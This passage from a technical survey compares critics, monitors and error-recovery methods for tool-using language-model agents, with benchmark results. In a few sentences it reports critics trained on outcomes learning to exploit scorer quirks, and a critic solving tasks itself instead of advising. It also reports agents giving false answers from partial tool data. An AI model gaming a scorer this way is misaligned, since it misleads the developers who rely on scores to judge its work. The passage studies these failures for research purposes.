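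More surprisingly, in the ablations, training on critiques alone beat training on corrections alone in every setting, by an average of 5 points, although the students never practised the corrected actions. A critique may explain a rule that applies to many situations, not just the one a correction addresses. But a critique such as "You should have asked for the date" also states the right action, so a student trained only on critiques may still learn something about corrections.

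### What the expert needs to know

The expert had information that the student lacked, including the reference actions, the simulated customer's hidden instructions and the scoring criteria. It also had a detailed prompt describing types of wrong actions, such as changing the wrong order or skipping a required check. *Beyond Corrected Actions* reports results on τ²-bench with the extra information, the detailed prompt or both removed.

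| Expert's help | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information and detailed prompt | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| Hidden information only | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Detailed prompt only | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Neither | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |

Removing the hidden information from the full version lowered scores by 7.5 points on average, while removing the detailed prompt lowered them by 2.7. This fits the view that a critique's quality is limited by the evidence behind it. It also explains how Gemma 4 31B could improve from its own critiques, by 4.3 points on τ²-bench and 7.9 on WebShop. As the expert, it had information that it lacked as the student, so this was not intrinsic self-correction.

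CAFT requires reference actions and scoring criteria only for the practice tasks, which makes it more practical than a critic that requires an oracle during deployment. But somebody still has to write them, and they may not exist for a company's own work.

### Why the student's mistakes matter

A simpler approach is to have the student copy the expert's successful runs. On WebShop, this left the three smaller students with scores between 15% and 19%, lower than before training, because they kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. They seem to have learned how the expert explores but not when it stops.

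On τ²-bench, copying the expert worked slightly better than CAFT for the two small Gemma models, and an even mixture of the two methods worked best, reaching 53.7% for E2B and 60.1% for E4B. For Nemotron, CAFT alone was best. Adding expert demonstrations to critiques can therefore help, but the expert's own success rate doesn't predict whether it will.

A second round of CAFT, using fresh runs from the trained students, raised every score on WebShop, by an average of 5.3 points. On τ²-bench, it raised the scores of the two small Gemma models, but Nemotron's score fell from 60.3% to 58.8% and Gemma 4 31B's from 69.4% to 65.4%.

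CAFT can also prepare an agent for reinforcement learning. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning, Nemotron scored about 5 points higher on held-out τ²-bench tasks if it had first been trained with CAFT than if it had started untrained or had first been trained to copy expert runs. The version that started from CAFT needed only about 60 steps to match the best result of the version that started untrained. This was a single case study, so other models may behave differently.

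CAFT does not directly teach recovery in PALADIN's sense, because the corrected action replaces the mistake, as if the agent could take its turn again. This works for a premature search, which does no lasting damage. But after a wrong booking, the agent needs to cancel the ticket or tell the user, and a correction that would have prevented the booking doesn't show it how to do either.

### Working without a separate critic

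A CAFT-trained agent saves time because it needs no review calls to a critic. It also can't be misled by a critic's false alarms, which even critics trained on specific errors raise fairly often.

Training an agent to recover from errors can also make it worse at ordinary calls. On the original GPT4Tools tests, where the tools couldn't return real errors, Polyakov and colleagues found that adding error corrections lowered success from 98.0% to 96.2% on familiar tools and from 95.7% to 94.3% on unfamiliar ones. Even this small loss matters because ordinary calls are far more common than failures in a well-run system.

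The developer must also be able to train the agent, which rules out many commercial models. A separate critic can serve several agents, as Gandhi and colleagues' critic did. But CAFT starts from each student's own mistakes, so a company that replaces its agent would have to collect new runs and train again. Lin and colleagues point out, however, that a fixed critic's feedback cannot improve over time.

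The most serious drawback of relying on an agent to correct itself is the loss of an independent check. If the agent hasn't been trained not to invent a travel date, no other model will stop the booking. A separate critic may miss the same error, but it can inspect the call before the tool runs, and its objections give the developer a record of where the agent goes wrong. PALADIN's agent consults its list of repairs only after something has visibly failed.

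## The case for critics trained on whether the agent succeeds

A critique can be accurate and well written without helping the agent. Some researchers therefore reward a critic only for whether the agent succeeds after reading its critique. Training then makes critiques that were followed by success more likely. The critic gets no list of errors and no example critiques to imitate, and the agent can stay unchanged during this training.

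### Convincing critiques and useful ones

An obvious alternative is to have a judge pick the better of two critiques and train the critic on those choices. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, compared this with a method they call RCO, which judges the revision instead. (They are a different team from the Yu and colleagues who built WildToolBench.) For each answer, the critic writes four critiques, and the model that wrote the answer revises it five times after each one. A judge model then compares every revision with the original. The reward for critique $c_i$ is its "critique utility",

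$$\text{CU}(c_i)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\text{PS}(y_{ij},y_0),$$

where $M$ is the number of revisions and PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision $y_{ij}$ to the original $y_0$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

The tasks ranged from summarisation to code, and none involved tools. With Llama 3 8B as the critic, RCO raised average utility from 75.8% to 84.3%, as scored by GPT-4. Training the critic on preferences between critiques instead lowered utility to 72.9%. Human evaluators preferred RCO's critiques in 38% of cases and the other trained critic's in 29.5%. The gap was larger for the resulting revisions, at 47.5% to 27%. The other critic's critiques were often more thorough, but their suggestions were vaguer.

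These results support judging a critique by its effect, although RCO's reward still depends on a judge's opinion of the revision.

### Forerunners in code and mathematics

The reward can be more objective for programs, because a revised program either passes its tests or doesn't. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this to train a critic called CTRL in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. In the first stage, a model that could see the test results wrote critiques, and the critic learned to write similar ones without seeing the results. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the critic whenever the revised program passed every test.

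On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88% on the first attempt. One revision raised this to 8.36% with the first-stage critic and 11.76% with the fully trained one. Most of the second stage's benefit came from revisions breaking fewer correct programs. The share of programs that went from right to wrong fell from 3.03% to 0.85%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose from 3.52% to 4.73%. An untrained critic that could see the test results also reached 11.76%, so on this benchmark training made up for not seeing them.

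*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a weakness in this kind of reward. A critic rewarded for correct final answers to maths problems became too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. A critic rewarded most for fixing wrong answers became too aggressive and risked spoiling right ones. Each critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

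Their remedy is to train the critic's judgement first. In stage one, the critic earns a reward $r_{\text{dis}}$ of 1 for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In stage two, its reward is

$$r=r_{\text{refine}}+0.2\,r_{\text{dis}},$$

where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is correct, and a further penalty keeps the critic close to its stage-one state. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.7% alone, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's reinforcement learning method and 58.4% with Critique-RL. For a smaller critic, skipping stage one or dropping the judgement terms from stage two cost about one to three points on two tests. The problem is real, but its effect there was modest.

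### How Caddie trains a critic

Polezhaev and colleagues published their method, Caddie, in October 2026. It trains a critic to advise an agent partway through a task, when there is no finished answer to mark right or wrong. The critic begins as an ordinary Qwen3-4B and learns as follows:

1. The agent, a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B, starts a task. The training program pauses it at a randomly chosen step $k$.
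2. The critic reads the record so far, $s_k$, and writes a group of $G=16$ critiques. Each contains an analysis and some advice.
3. The program makes a copy of the record for each critique and appends the critique to it. The agent continues from each copy until the task ends.
4. Each critique receives the final score of the run that followed it, or the average if there were several runs.
5. The program updates the critic, making critiques that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

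If $N$ is the number of runs per critique and $R(\tau^{(i,n)})$ the final score of run $n$ after critique $i$, the reward and the group-normalised advantage are

$$R_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R(\tau^{(i,n)}),\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

with $\mu_R$ standing for the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ for its standard deviation. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update, and it applies equally to every word of the critique.

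Suppose the agent has just searched for buses on the 15th, a date it invented, and the critic writes four critiques. The first points out that the user hasn't given a date. The agent asks, books the right bus and scores 1. The second warns that the date may be wrong, so the agent guesses another one and scores 0. The third recommends comparing fares and the fourth approves the search, and both lead to a ticket for the 15th and a score of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, which gives the first critique an advantage of

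$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx 1.73$$

and the others $-0.58$ each. The critic has learned something about premature searches without anyone naming or labelling the error.

The algorithm learns by comparing critiques within a group, so it discards any group in which every critique gets the same score. Luck can also distort a critique's score when the critique gets only one run. For a critique that leads to success half the time, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5 with one run and 0.22 when averaged over five. Polezhaev and colleagues nevertheless found similar final results with one run and with five, so they used one.

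A subtler problem is that training can reinforce harmful critiques, because each critique is compared only with others in its group. Suppose the agent would succeed 90% of the time without a critique, while half the critiques reduce this to 60% and the other half to 40%. The 60% critiques would still tend to receive positive advantages. Polezhaev and colleagues tried comparing each critique with the agent's unaided success rate instead. In one training run, this version improved early but later fell behind the standard one. They tracked it on only 20 questions, too few to settle which is better.

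### Results on the training tasks

MuSiQue is a set of questions that each require facts from two to four passages. The agent searched either 20 supplied passages or all of Wikipedia. Polezhaev and colleagues trained one critic for each setting and another for ALFWorld's household tasks. The table gives success rates with Qwen3-4B as the agent. A "prompted" critic has instructions but no special training.

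| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.56% | 10.38% | 23.79% |
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 23.25% | 16.06% | 20.24% |
| Prompted Kimi K3 | 29.13% | 19.19% | 30.22% |
| Caddie | 46.88% | 21.13% | 49.72% |

The prompted Qwen3-4B is the same model as Caddie's critic before training, so training accounts for nearly all the gain with supplied passages. With Wikipedia, more than half the gain came from having a critic at all, and Caddie's lead over prompted Kimi K3, a much stronger model, is within the margin of error.

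The same MuSiQue critics then advised three agents that had played no part in their training.

| Agent and source | No critic | Prompted Qwen3-4B | Prompted Kimi K3 | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, passages | 28.44% | 34.75% | 36.00% | 41.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, passages | 46.63% | 45.31% | 41.13% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3, passages | 38.56% | 34.44% | 30.19% | 51.00% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Wikipedia | 19.94% | 20.50% | 20.06% | 20.75% |
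| Qwen3.8-27B, Wikipedia | 26.69% | 23.69% | 21.44% | 27.50% |
| Kimi K3, Wikipedia | 20.06% | 19.75% | 18.75% | 26.25% |

With supplied passages, Kimi K3 did worse when it acted as its own critic, but gained more than 12 points from a much smaller trained critic. The two Qwen agents, however, gained less than a point with Wikipedia.

The scores may partly reflect the rules of the test. The test required answers to match a reference answer almost word for word and limited the agent's context to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Kimi K3 alone scored below Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests the test doesn't measure only ability. A critic rewarded by this scoring may have learned, in part, to steer agents towards answers that the scorer accepts.

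The timing of the critique also mattered. When Polezhaev and colleagues gave the critique at a fixed step, moving it from step 3 to step 4 raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 17.75% to 30.88%.

### Transfer to other tasks

Polezhaev and colleagues next used the MuSiQue critics, without further training, on DeepDive (a set of difficult web-search questions) and on the retail and airline parts of τ³-bench (the successor to τ²-bench).

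| Agent and task | No critic | Prompted Kimi K3 | Caddie (passages) | Caddie (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, DeepDive | 26.95% | 27.34% | 29.10% | 34.38% |
| Qwen3-4B, retail | 44.69% | 40.31% | 45.00% | 48.75% |
| Qwen3-4B, airline | 31.25% | 27.50% | 37.50% | 36.88% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, DeepDive | 48.83% | 41.80% | 44.53% | 49.80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, retail | 50.31% | 59.69% | 59.06% | 58.12% |
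| Qwen3.8-27B, airline | 74.38% | 62.50% | 75.63% | 78.12% |

The critic trained on Wikipedia search improved all six averages, even though its training included no customer-service conversations. But the critic trained on supplied passages lowered the larger agent's DeepDive score by more than four points. Some of the gains are also small. The best airline result for Qwen3.8-27B is six more successes in 160 runs, which cover only 20 different tasks.

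Polezhaev and colleagues also tested Agent-RRM, a critic that learned from a teacher model's reasoning, critiques and scores. With Qwen3.8-27B, it cut the success rate on airline tasks from 74.38% to 49.38%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Agent-RRM's critiques were meant to guide revisions of completed attempts, not decisions during a task.

In one retail case, a customer wanted a new delivery address and a different watch strap, but changing the watch would lock the address. After a prompted critic recommended more checks, the agent changed the watch first and could no longer update the address. With Caddie's advice, it changed the address first and completed both requests.

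The most useful advice also depended on the agent. On DeepDive, Qwen3-4B tended to stop too early and did best after advice to search for something specific. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence, and did best when the critic told it to answer. Because the agents decided when to ask for help, these patterns don't prove that the advice caused the better results. They do suggest that a critic that always gives the same advice would suit only some agents.

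*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found similar transfer with a closely related method. Its small advisor also learns only from the final score, but it usually advises before the agent answers or after a complete first attempt. On a test of tax calculations, an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, while a trained one raised it to 76.8%. The same trained advisor raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 problems.

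Another advisor, trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced the steps Gemini 3 Pro needed for coding tasks by 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3, without lowering its success rate. The 24.6% reduction given in the abstract is for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### When the critic solves the task itself

A critic rewarded for the agent's success gets the same reward whether it guides the agent or does the agent's work. In Polezhaev and colleagues' trials on step-by-step maths problems, the critic began after a few hundred training steps to supply solutions for the agent to follow.

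The reward explains why. Suppose a good hint leads the agent to the right answer 60% of the time, while a complete, correct solution that the agent copies leads there every time. In a group containing both, the difference between their advantages is

$$\hat A_{\text{sol}}-\hat A_{\text{hint}}=\frac{1-0.6}{\sigma_R}>0,$$

so training favours the solution. No hint can beat it, because 1 is the highest possible score.

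The training score may rise, but the result is what Gandhi and colleagues call "backseat driving". They tried to prevent it by training their coding critic only on general guidance, but a pure outcome reward doesn't impose that restriction.

Tasks that require tools reduce the critic's incentive to answer the question itself, because it can't state an answer that the agent hasn't yet found. The incentive returns once the evidence is in the record. In one DeepDive example, the agent had found the right paper, and Caddie's critic told it to return the exact title as its final answer. The critic's instructions for MuSiQue had prohibited it from answering the question. The advice worked, whereas a prompted critic had another agent check details until that agent ran out of budget. Still, this kind of help depends on the critic reading the evidence correctly.

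### Critics that go out of date

A fixed critic may lose its value as the agent learns and its mistakes change. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, therefore train the agent and the critic together in a system called ECHO. (This is not the team behind *From Uncertainty to Action*.) The agent attempts a task and receives a score $s_o$. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight diagnoses, and the agent makes a new attempt after each one. If a new attempt scores $s_r$, the critic's reward is

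$$r_c=\ln\frac{1-s_o+\eta}{1-s_r+\eta},\qquad \eta=0.1.$$

Both models then learn from the same batch. The formula gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns a reward of 0.29, compared with 0.05 for going from 0.10 to 0.15. But the eight diagnoses share the same $s_o$, which cancels out when ECHO normalises the rewards within the group, so in practice the formula only widens the gaps between high final scores.

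The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning of the agent with two versions of ECHO, one of which keeps the critic frozen. SciWorld is a set of simulated science experiments, and DeepSearch consists of questions that require several searches.

| Agent and test | No critic in training | Frozen critic | Critic trained with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
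| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, SciWorld | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepSearch | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 83.55 | 84.99 | 89.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 89.50 | 92.50 | 93.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciWorld | 81.24 | 72.19 | 85.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSearch | 42.25 | 42.50 | 46.75 |

Training the critic alongside the agent gave the best result every time, and on SciWorld using a frozen critic was much worse than using none. Li and colleagues attribute this to the frozen critic going out of date. But that critic seems never to have been trained, so the comparison can't show whether it did badly because it went out of date or because it was never good.

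The recorded critiques are more direct evidence that an agent's needs change during training. On WebShop, the share of critiques offering only general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, while the share identifying a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Late in training, a second attempt guided by the critic improved the score by 7.5 points on average, compared with 0.2 points for a second attempt without the critic.

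An experiment by Polezhaev and colleagues tests staleness more cleanly. They first trained Qwen3-4B directly on MuSiQue with supplied passages until it stopped improving at 49.69%, slightly better than the untrained agent had done with Caddie's help. A critic trained with the original agent raised the improved agent's score by only 2 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent raised it by almost 14, to 63.56%. The older critic had lost most of its value, but the new one could still help an agent that had finished its own training. With Wikipedia search, the older critic did as well as the new one, so retraining the agent doesn't always make its critic obsolete.

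### The price of learning from outcomes

Each critique that Caddie learns from requires the agent to finish the task at least once. Training on MuSiQue took about 2,000 updates with a batch size of 128. If the batch size counts critiques, the agent completed roughly a quarter of a million runs, not including those in discarded groups. This is feasible with a small agent on eight graphics processors, but much less so with an expensive commercial model. Asawa and colleagues estimated that even 32,000 calls to a frontier model would cost thousands of dollars, so they trained with cheaper models and relied on transfer.

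The environment must also let the agent return to the same point many times. For searches over a fixed set of documents, the training program can replay the earlier steps. For a coding task, it may have to restore files and running programs. An agent can't buy the same seat 16 times on a live booking service to compare 16 pieces of advice, so a developer would need a realistic simulator.

This training depends on an accurate final score. Li and colleagues warn that if the score is noisy or biased, the critic can learn to exploit the scorer's quirks, and the agent may learn to do the same. In the bus example, a scorer that checks only for a booking confirmation would count the ticket for the 15th as a success, and training would reinforce the critique that approved the search.

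## What a critic misses when it waits for an error message

When Vuddanti and colleagues complain that critics are reactive, they conflate three limits, each of which can occur without the others. A critic may be late, commenting on an action only after it has run. It may be error-triggered, doing nothing until something visibly fails. Or it may be local, repairing one call while leaving a bad plan in place.

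### Late, error-triggered and local critics

In the bus booking, a late critic would flag the wrong date only after the user had a ticket for the 15th. An error-triggered critic would never flag it, because neither tool returned an error. A local critic might correct the date to the 12th, but if that day were full, it might keep adjusting the same search when the agent should ask about another day.

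| System | When it reviews an action | What starts the review | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | After the whole attempt | A sign that the attempt is failing | The approach to the next attempt |
| ToolCritic | After the call | Every turn | One turn |
| Reinforced Agent | Before the call | Every call | One call |
| PALADIN | After the call | A visible failure | The next several steps |
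| Coding critics of Gandhi and colleagues | After five or ten steps | A fixed schedule | The general course of the run |

ToolCritic and PALADIN are both late, but only ToolCritic is local, and only PALADIN is error-triggered, even though its developers call it proactive. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) use narrower terms in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They call a safeguard "reactive" if it applies only at the moment of failure and "single-step" if it can't detect patterns such as repeated retries. Their own Monitor, a stronger model that watches the agent, looks for such patterns, but only once an error has appeared.

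A critic's delay matters most when an action can't be undone. An agent can redo a bad search with little time lost, but once it has made a payment or sent a message, the critic can only recommend ways to limit the damage. Ta and colleagues call this the state recovery problem. To restore an alarm it has deleted, for example, an agent needs a record of the earlier setting, and keeping enough history to reverse any mistake takes a lot of resources in long tasks.

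Retrying a call can add to the damage. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested a simple safeguard that sends every call twice. The safeguard repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. Developers can choose when the critic reviews a call separately for each tool. Review before execution is worth the delay for a booking, while a search can usually run first.

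### Reflection before the action

*MIRROR* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a review before execution to the kind of reflection that Reflexion does afterwards. A planner splits the task into subtasks, a tool agent chooses a tool and arguments for each, and an answer agent writes the reply. Each agent scores its work before passing it on, and revises it if the score is below a threshold. The same model does the work and scores it, with no new information, so this is a form of intrinsic self-correction.

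Reflection after the action relies on two memories. A short-term memory stores the failed calls and self-assessments for the current subtask so the tool agent can avoid repeating a mistake. A long-term memory stores the whole trajectory. If execution fails or the final answer scores too low, the planner uses the trajectory to make a new plan.

In one example, a user wants hiking trails in several national parks and location details for each city. The tool agent first chooses poor arguments and corrects them before the call runs. The answer is still incomplete because the planner left out a subtask. Only the review of the whole run reveals this, and the second plan includes the missing subtask.

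Guo and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of reflection with GPT-4o Mini on StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool-use tasks.

| Reflection | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| After the action only | 78.7% |
| Before the action only | 80.5% |
| Both | 85.7% |

Used separately, the two kinds of reflection add 0.9 and 2.7 points, and the smaller gain could be noise. Together they add 7.9 points. One likely reason is that the answer agent's score helps decide whether the planner tries again, so removing "before" reflection also removes a trigger for "after" reflection.

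The label "before the action" also doesn't fully fit, because the answer agent scores its reply after all the tools have run. Removing that check alone lowered completion the most, to 79.4%. Removing the tool agent's check, which could stop a wrong booking, lowered it to 81.3%. The evidence for reviewing calls before they run is therefore a difference of 4.4 points. Completion rates also don't count damage done in earlier rounds, and preventing that damage is the main reason to review a booking early.

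Completion peaked at five rounds of reflection and fell to 82.3% at seven. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under many constraints, GPT-4o with MIRROR always delivered a plan. With a standard method that alternates reasoning and action, it did so 85.6% of the time. But only 2.2% of the plans met every constraint under either method.

### Other comparisons of early and late review

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) compared an early reviewer, copied from Ta and colleagues' design, with a late check that attached a notice to suspicious tool results. It tested both with two DeepSeek V4 models on 80 tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark that plants faults in tools. The notices raised completion by 15 points, while the reviewer raised it by 3.75 points, a gain that could be chance. The notices added 13 cents to the total bill, and the reviewer added $9.24.

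This comparison favors the late check, because a reviewer that reads only a proposed call can't see a fault in its result. The reproduction also used a generic prompt and different models from the original, so a better-tuned reviewer might have helped more.

Other errors are visible before anything runs. In an airline task described by Ta and colleagues, the agent tried to book a flight without first checking for seats, and the reviewer stopped it. With review, breaches of company policy fell from 31% to 18% of all failures on τ²-bench. Average success rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, although all of the gain came from the telephone-company tasks. *RubricRefine* (2026) also reviews planned tool calls without running them, scoring them against a rubric based on the available tools.

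Neither experiment ran the same critic both before and after irreversible actions, so the case for reviewing those actions early rests mainly on the argument that a later review can't prevent the damage.

### Noticing, naming and repairing an error

A critic that reviews at the right time must still recognise an error. For CRITICTOOL, Huang and colleagues gave models the opening steps of a tool-using task, cut off at a random point. The last step contained either one of five error patterns or no error. If the agent had made a mistake, the model had to notice it, name its type and produce the right call. If the environment had failed, the model had to retry a few times and then either move on to another part of the task or stop and ask the user. The test set has 1,490 basic examples and 1,250 harder ones with distractions such as long unrelated conversations and extra tools.

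The table gives separate scores, in per cent, for handling the agent's own mistakes.

| Model | Noticing | Naming the type | Correcting the tool | Correcting the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.59 | 55.70 | 84.89 | 77.63 |
| GPT-4o | 78.71 | 69.70 | 86.05 | 80.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.18 | 62.90 | 71.36 | 58.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.14 | 52.81 | 82.59 | 77.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.77 | 68.09 | 78.26 | 69.11 |
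| Llama 3 8B | 56.39 | 29.24 | 73.81 | 65.17 |

Claude 3.5 scored about 26 points lower at classifying errors than at detecting them, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 33 points lower. These gaps aren't the exact share of detected errors that the models misclassified, because the detection score also covers steps with no error, while the classification score covers only faulty ones. But a model can evidently detect that a call is wrong without classifying the error correctly. Llama 3 8B did poorly at both but often produced the right call anyway, which agrees with Li's finding that a model may correct an error it hasn't detected.

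The scores for noticing errors also overstate the models' ability, because many errors came with a message pointing to the problem, as usually happens when an agent calls a non-existent tool or passes bad arguments. When the agent chose an unsuitable tool but gave it valid arguments, the tool returned a normal result. Huang and colleagues found that models handled these cases worse, often ignoring the error or changing the call without recognising what was wrong. Weaker models also flagged correct steps as faulty.

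Models did worse still on errors they made during ordinary tasks. On the four benchmarks that Huang and colleagues studied before building CRITICTOOL, GPT-4o recovered from between 17% and 54% of its errors. Unlike an agent in the middle of a booking, a model taking the CRITICTOOL test knows that its job is to judge the last step, which is the only place the mistake can be.

### Failures with and without an error message

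In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether models detect faults during a task, using 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard with a single fault planted in each affected run. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the tool returned a correctly formatted value with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. The six models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning.

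Kraishan collected 1,920 trials and excluded those in which the planned fault never occurred. A judge model then received the call, the result and the agent's next message, but no information about whether there had been a fault. It labeled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, and its labels matched a human reader's in 86% of the cases both had coded.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
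|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A wrong value in the right format | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

Agents scored between 91% and 92% on all three faults that produced an error message, although the faults required quite different responses. The agents seem to have been reacting mainly to the message.

The 58.8% overstates how often agents noticed a wrong value, because they also raised objections when nothing was wrong. Suppose agents that failed to notice the wrong value still objected at the fault-free rate. If $q$ is the share of wrong values they really noticed, then

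$$0.588=q+(1-q)\times 0.268,\qquad q\approx 0.44.$$

The same calculation gives 88% for announced failures. The correction is rough, but it suggests that agents missed more than half of the wrong values.

Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this didn't improve their detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. An earlier experiment in *Tools Fail* found that a short warning did help, but the models in that experiment were asked to judge a single output, while Kraishan's had to notice the problem while carrying out a plan.

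The reasoning models objected to faulty results about 9 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, changed their next action about 10 points more often, and recovered no more often. The difference in detection was clear only for Qwen3, and part of it may come from the measurement, because the judge counted a problem as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it. Kaynar and colleagues did find that reasoning offers some protection. When they had four agents act without writing out their reasoning, the share of planted-fault runs that ended in a false or unsupported answer rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

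An agent that notices a fault may still fail to recover from it. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. When a tool was missing, which agents nearly always noticed, only 39.9% of runs reached the state of a fault-free run. A retry can't restore a missing tool, so the agent has to change its plan, and a local critic won't help much with that. Wrong values barely affected the final state, but they can cause mistakes that a test of the final state won't detect. For example, an agent can read a wrong fare and report it to the user without changing anything in the booking system.

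### An error-triggered monitor at work

The Monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues shows how much a critic can miss if it waits for an error. They planted faults in files, databases and web services, and ran four agents, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Haiku 4.5. When a tool refused access, the agents usually reported that they couldn't finish. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a false or unsupported answer. One agent received only half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

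Once an error had appeared, the Monitor reviewed every step. It also checked final answers with code, looking for the stated figures in the tool results and recalculating sums, averages and counts. Across all faults, this raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%.

With partial data, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The truncated results contained no error message, and the Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs in this condition. Some of those runs needed no correction, since the planted fault doesn't always change the result. But even checking every answer would miss many of these errors. The $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received, so recalculating it would give the same wrong total.

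Telling the agents never to invent figures also failed here, with false answers going from 38% to 40%. The agents had not noticed that rows were missing, so they weren't knowingly making anything up.

### What a transcript leaves out

Even a careful critic can miss a tool failure that produces no error message. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) sent four searches to a commercial service. A search for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 results when they wrote the range as "51,200". When they wrote it as "51-200", the service ignored the filter, reported success and returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no range. A critic given only the "51-200" search would have no evidence of the fault. The researchers could detect it because they had also run the search without the range.

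The transcript may also omit what happened between the agent and the service. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out that other software can alter a call on the way. A reader who sees only the call and its result will then wrongly blame the model. Missing information can be just as misleading. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) counts a result as a silent failure if the call appears successful but the information is inadequate for the task and nobody discloses this. For example, an otherwise harmless database limit can cause a serious error when an agent treats a partial list as complete.

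The detector in Outcome Monitors adds some of the missing knowledge. Panthi and Abdelfattah gave it records of fault-free runs, from which it learned rules about each tool's results. For example, a price may always be positive, an order's status may always come from a short list, or a result may always repeat the date in the request. The detector kept a rule only if it held in every example, and each type of rule needed a minimum number of examples. It extracted 15,041 rules from 400 runs in under two seconds, without calling a language model. It never used rules learned from the task it was checking.

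Suppose FindBus has always repeated the requested date, but now answers a request for 12 March with buses for 3 December. The detector leaves the result in place but adds a notice with the broken rule and a list of other tools that could do the job. The agent may follow the notice or ignore it.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested two DeepSeek V4 models and two Qwen 3.7 models, with and without notices, on 80 ToolMaze tasks with faults that gave no error message. The notices raised completions from 35 to 90 out of 320, turning 62 failures into successes and seven successes into failures. A separate test with MiniMax M3 showed a similar gain, from 5 to 20 out of 80. Notices still helped when the DeepSeek models had a large allowance for thinking, raising completions from 27 to 55 out of 160.

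The detector has information about what a tool's results normally look like, which a critic can't learn from one transcript. It also has a list of tools that can replace one another, and this list seems to have produced the gain. Without it, agents did no better than with no notice, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 points. Details about the broken rule made no detectable difference. A notice that a price looks wrong may not help an agent decide what to do next unless it also names another price service to try.

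Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, also found that agents benefit from knowing their options. They planted announced and silent faults across ten sets of tasks, and performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set. The test was severe, with up to a 40% chance of a fault on each call. They then gave Qwen3-4B a record of alternative tools, rules for recovery, and how often past runs had recovered from each kind of error. Its success rate under faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining.

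Learned patterns catch only results that look unusual. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the detector on eight more kinds of fault, based on reports of real incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the rules. It caught about 46% of them overall, including 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers but only 6 of 27 in ordinary text. It would also pass the premature bus search, because the error is in what the agent asked for, and a list of buses for the 15th is a normal result.

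### Evidence that a result is wrong

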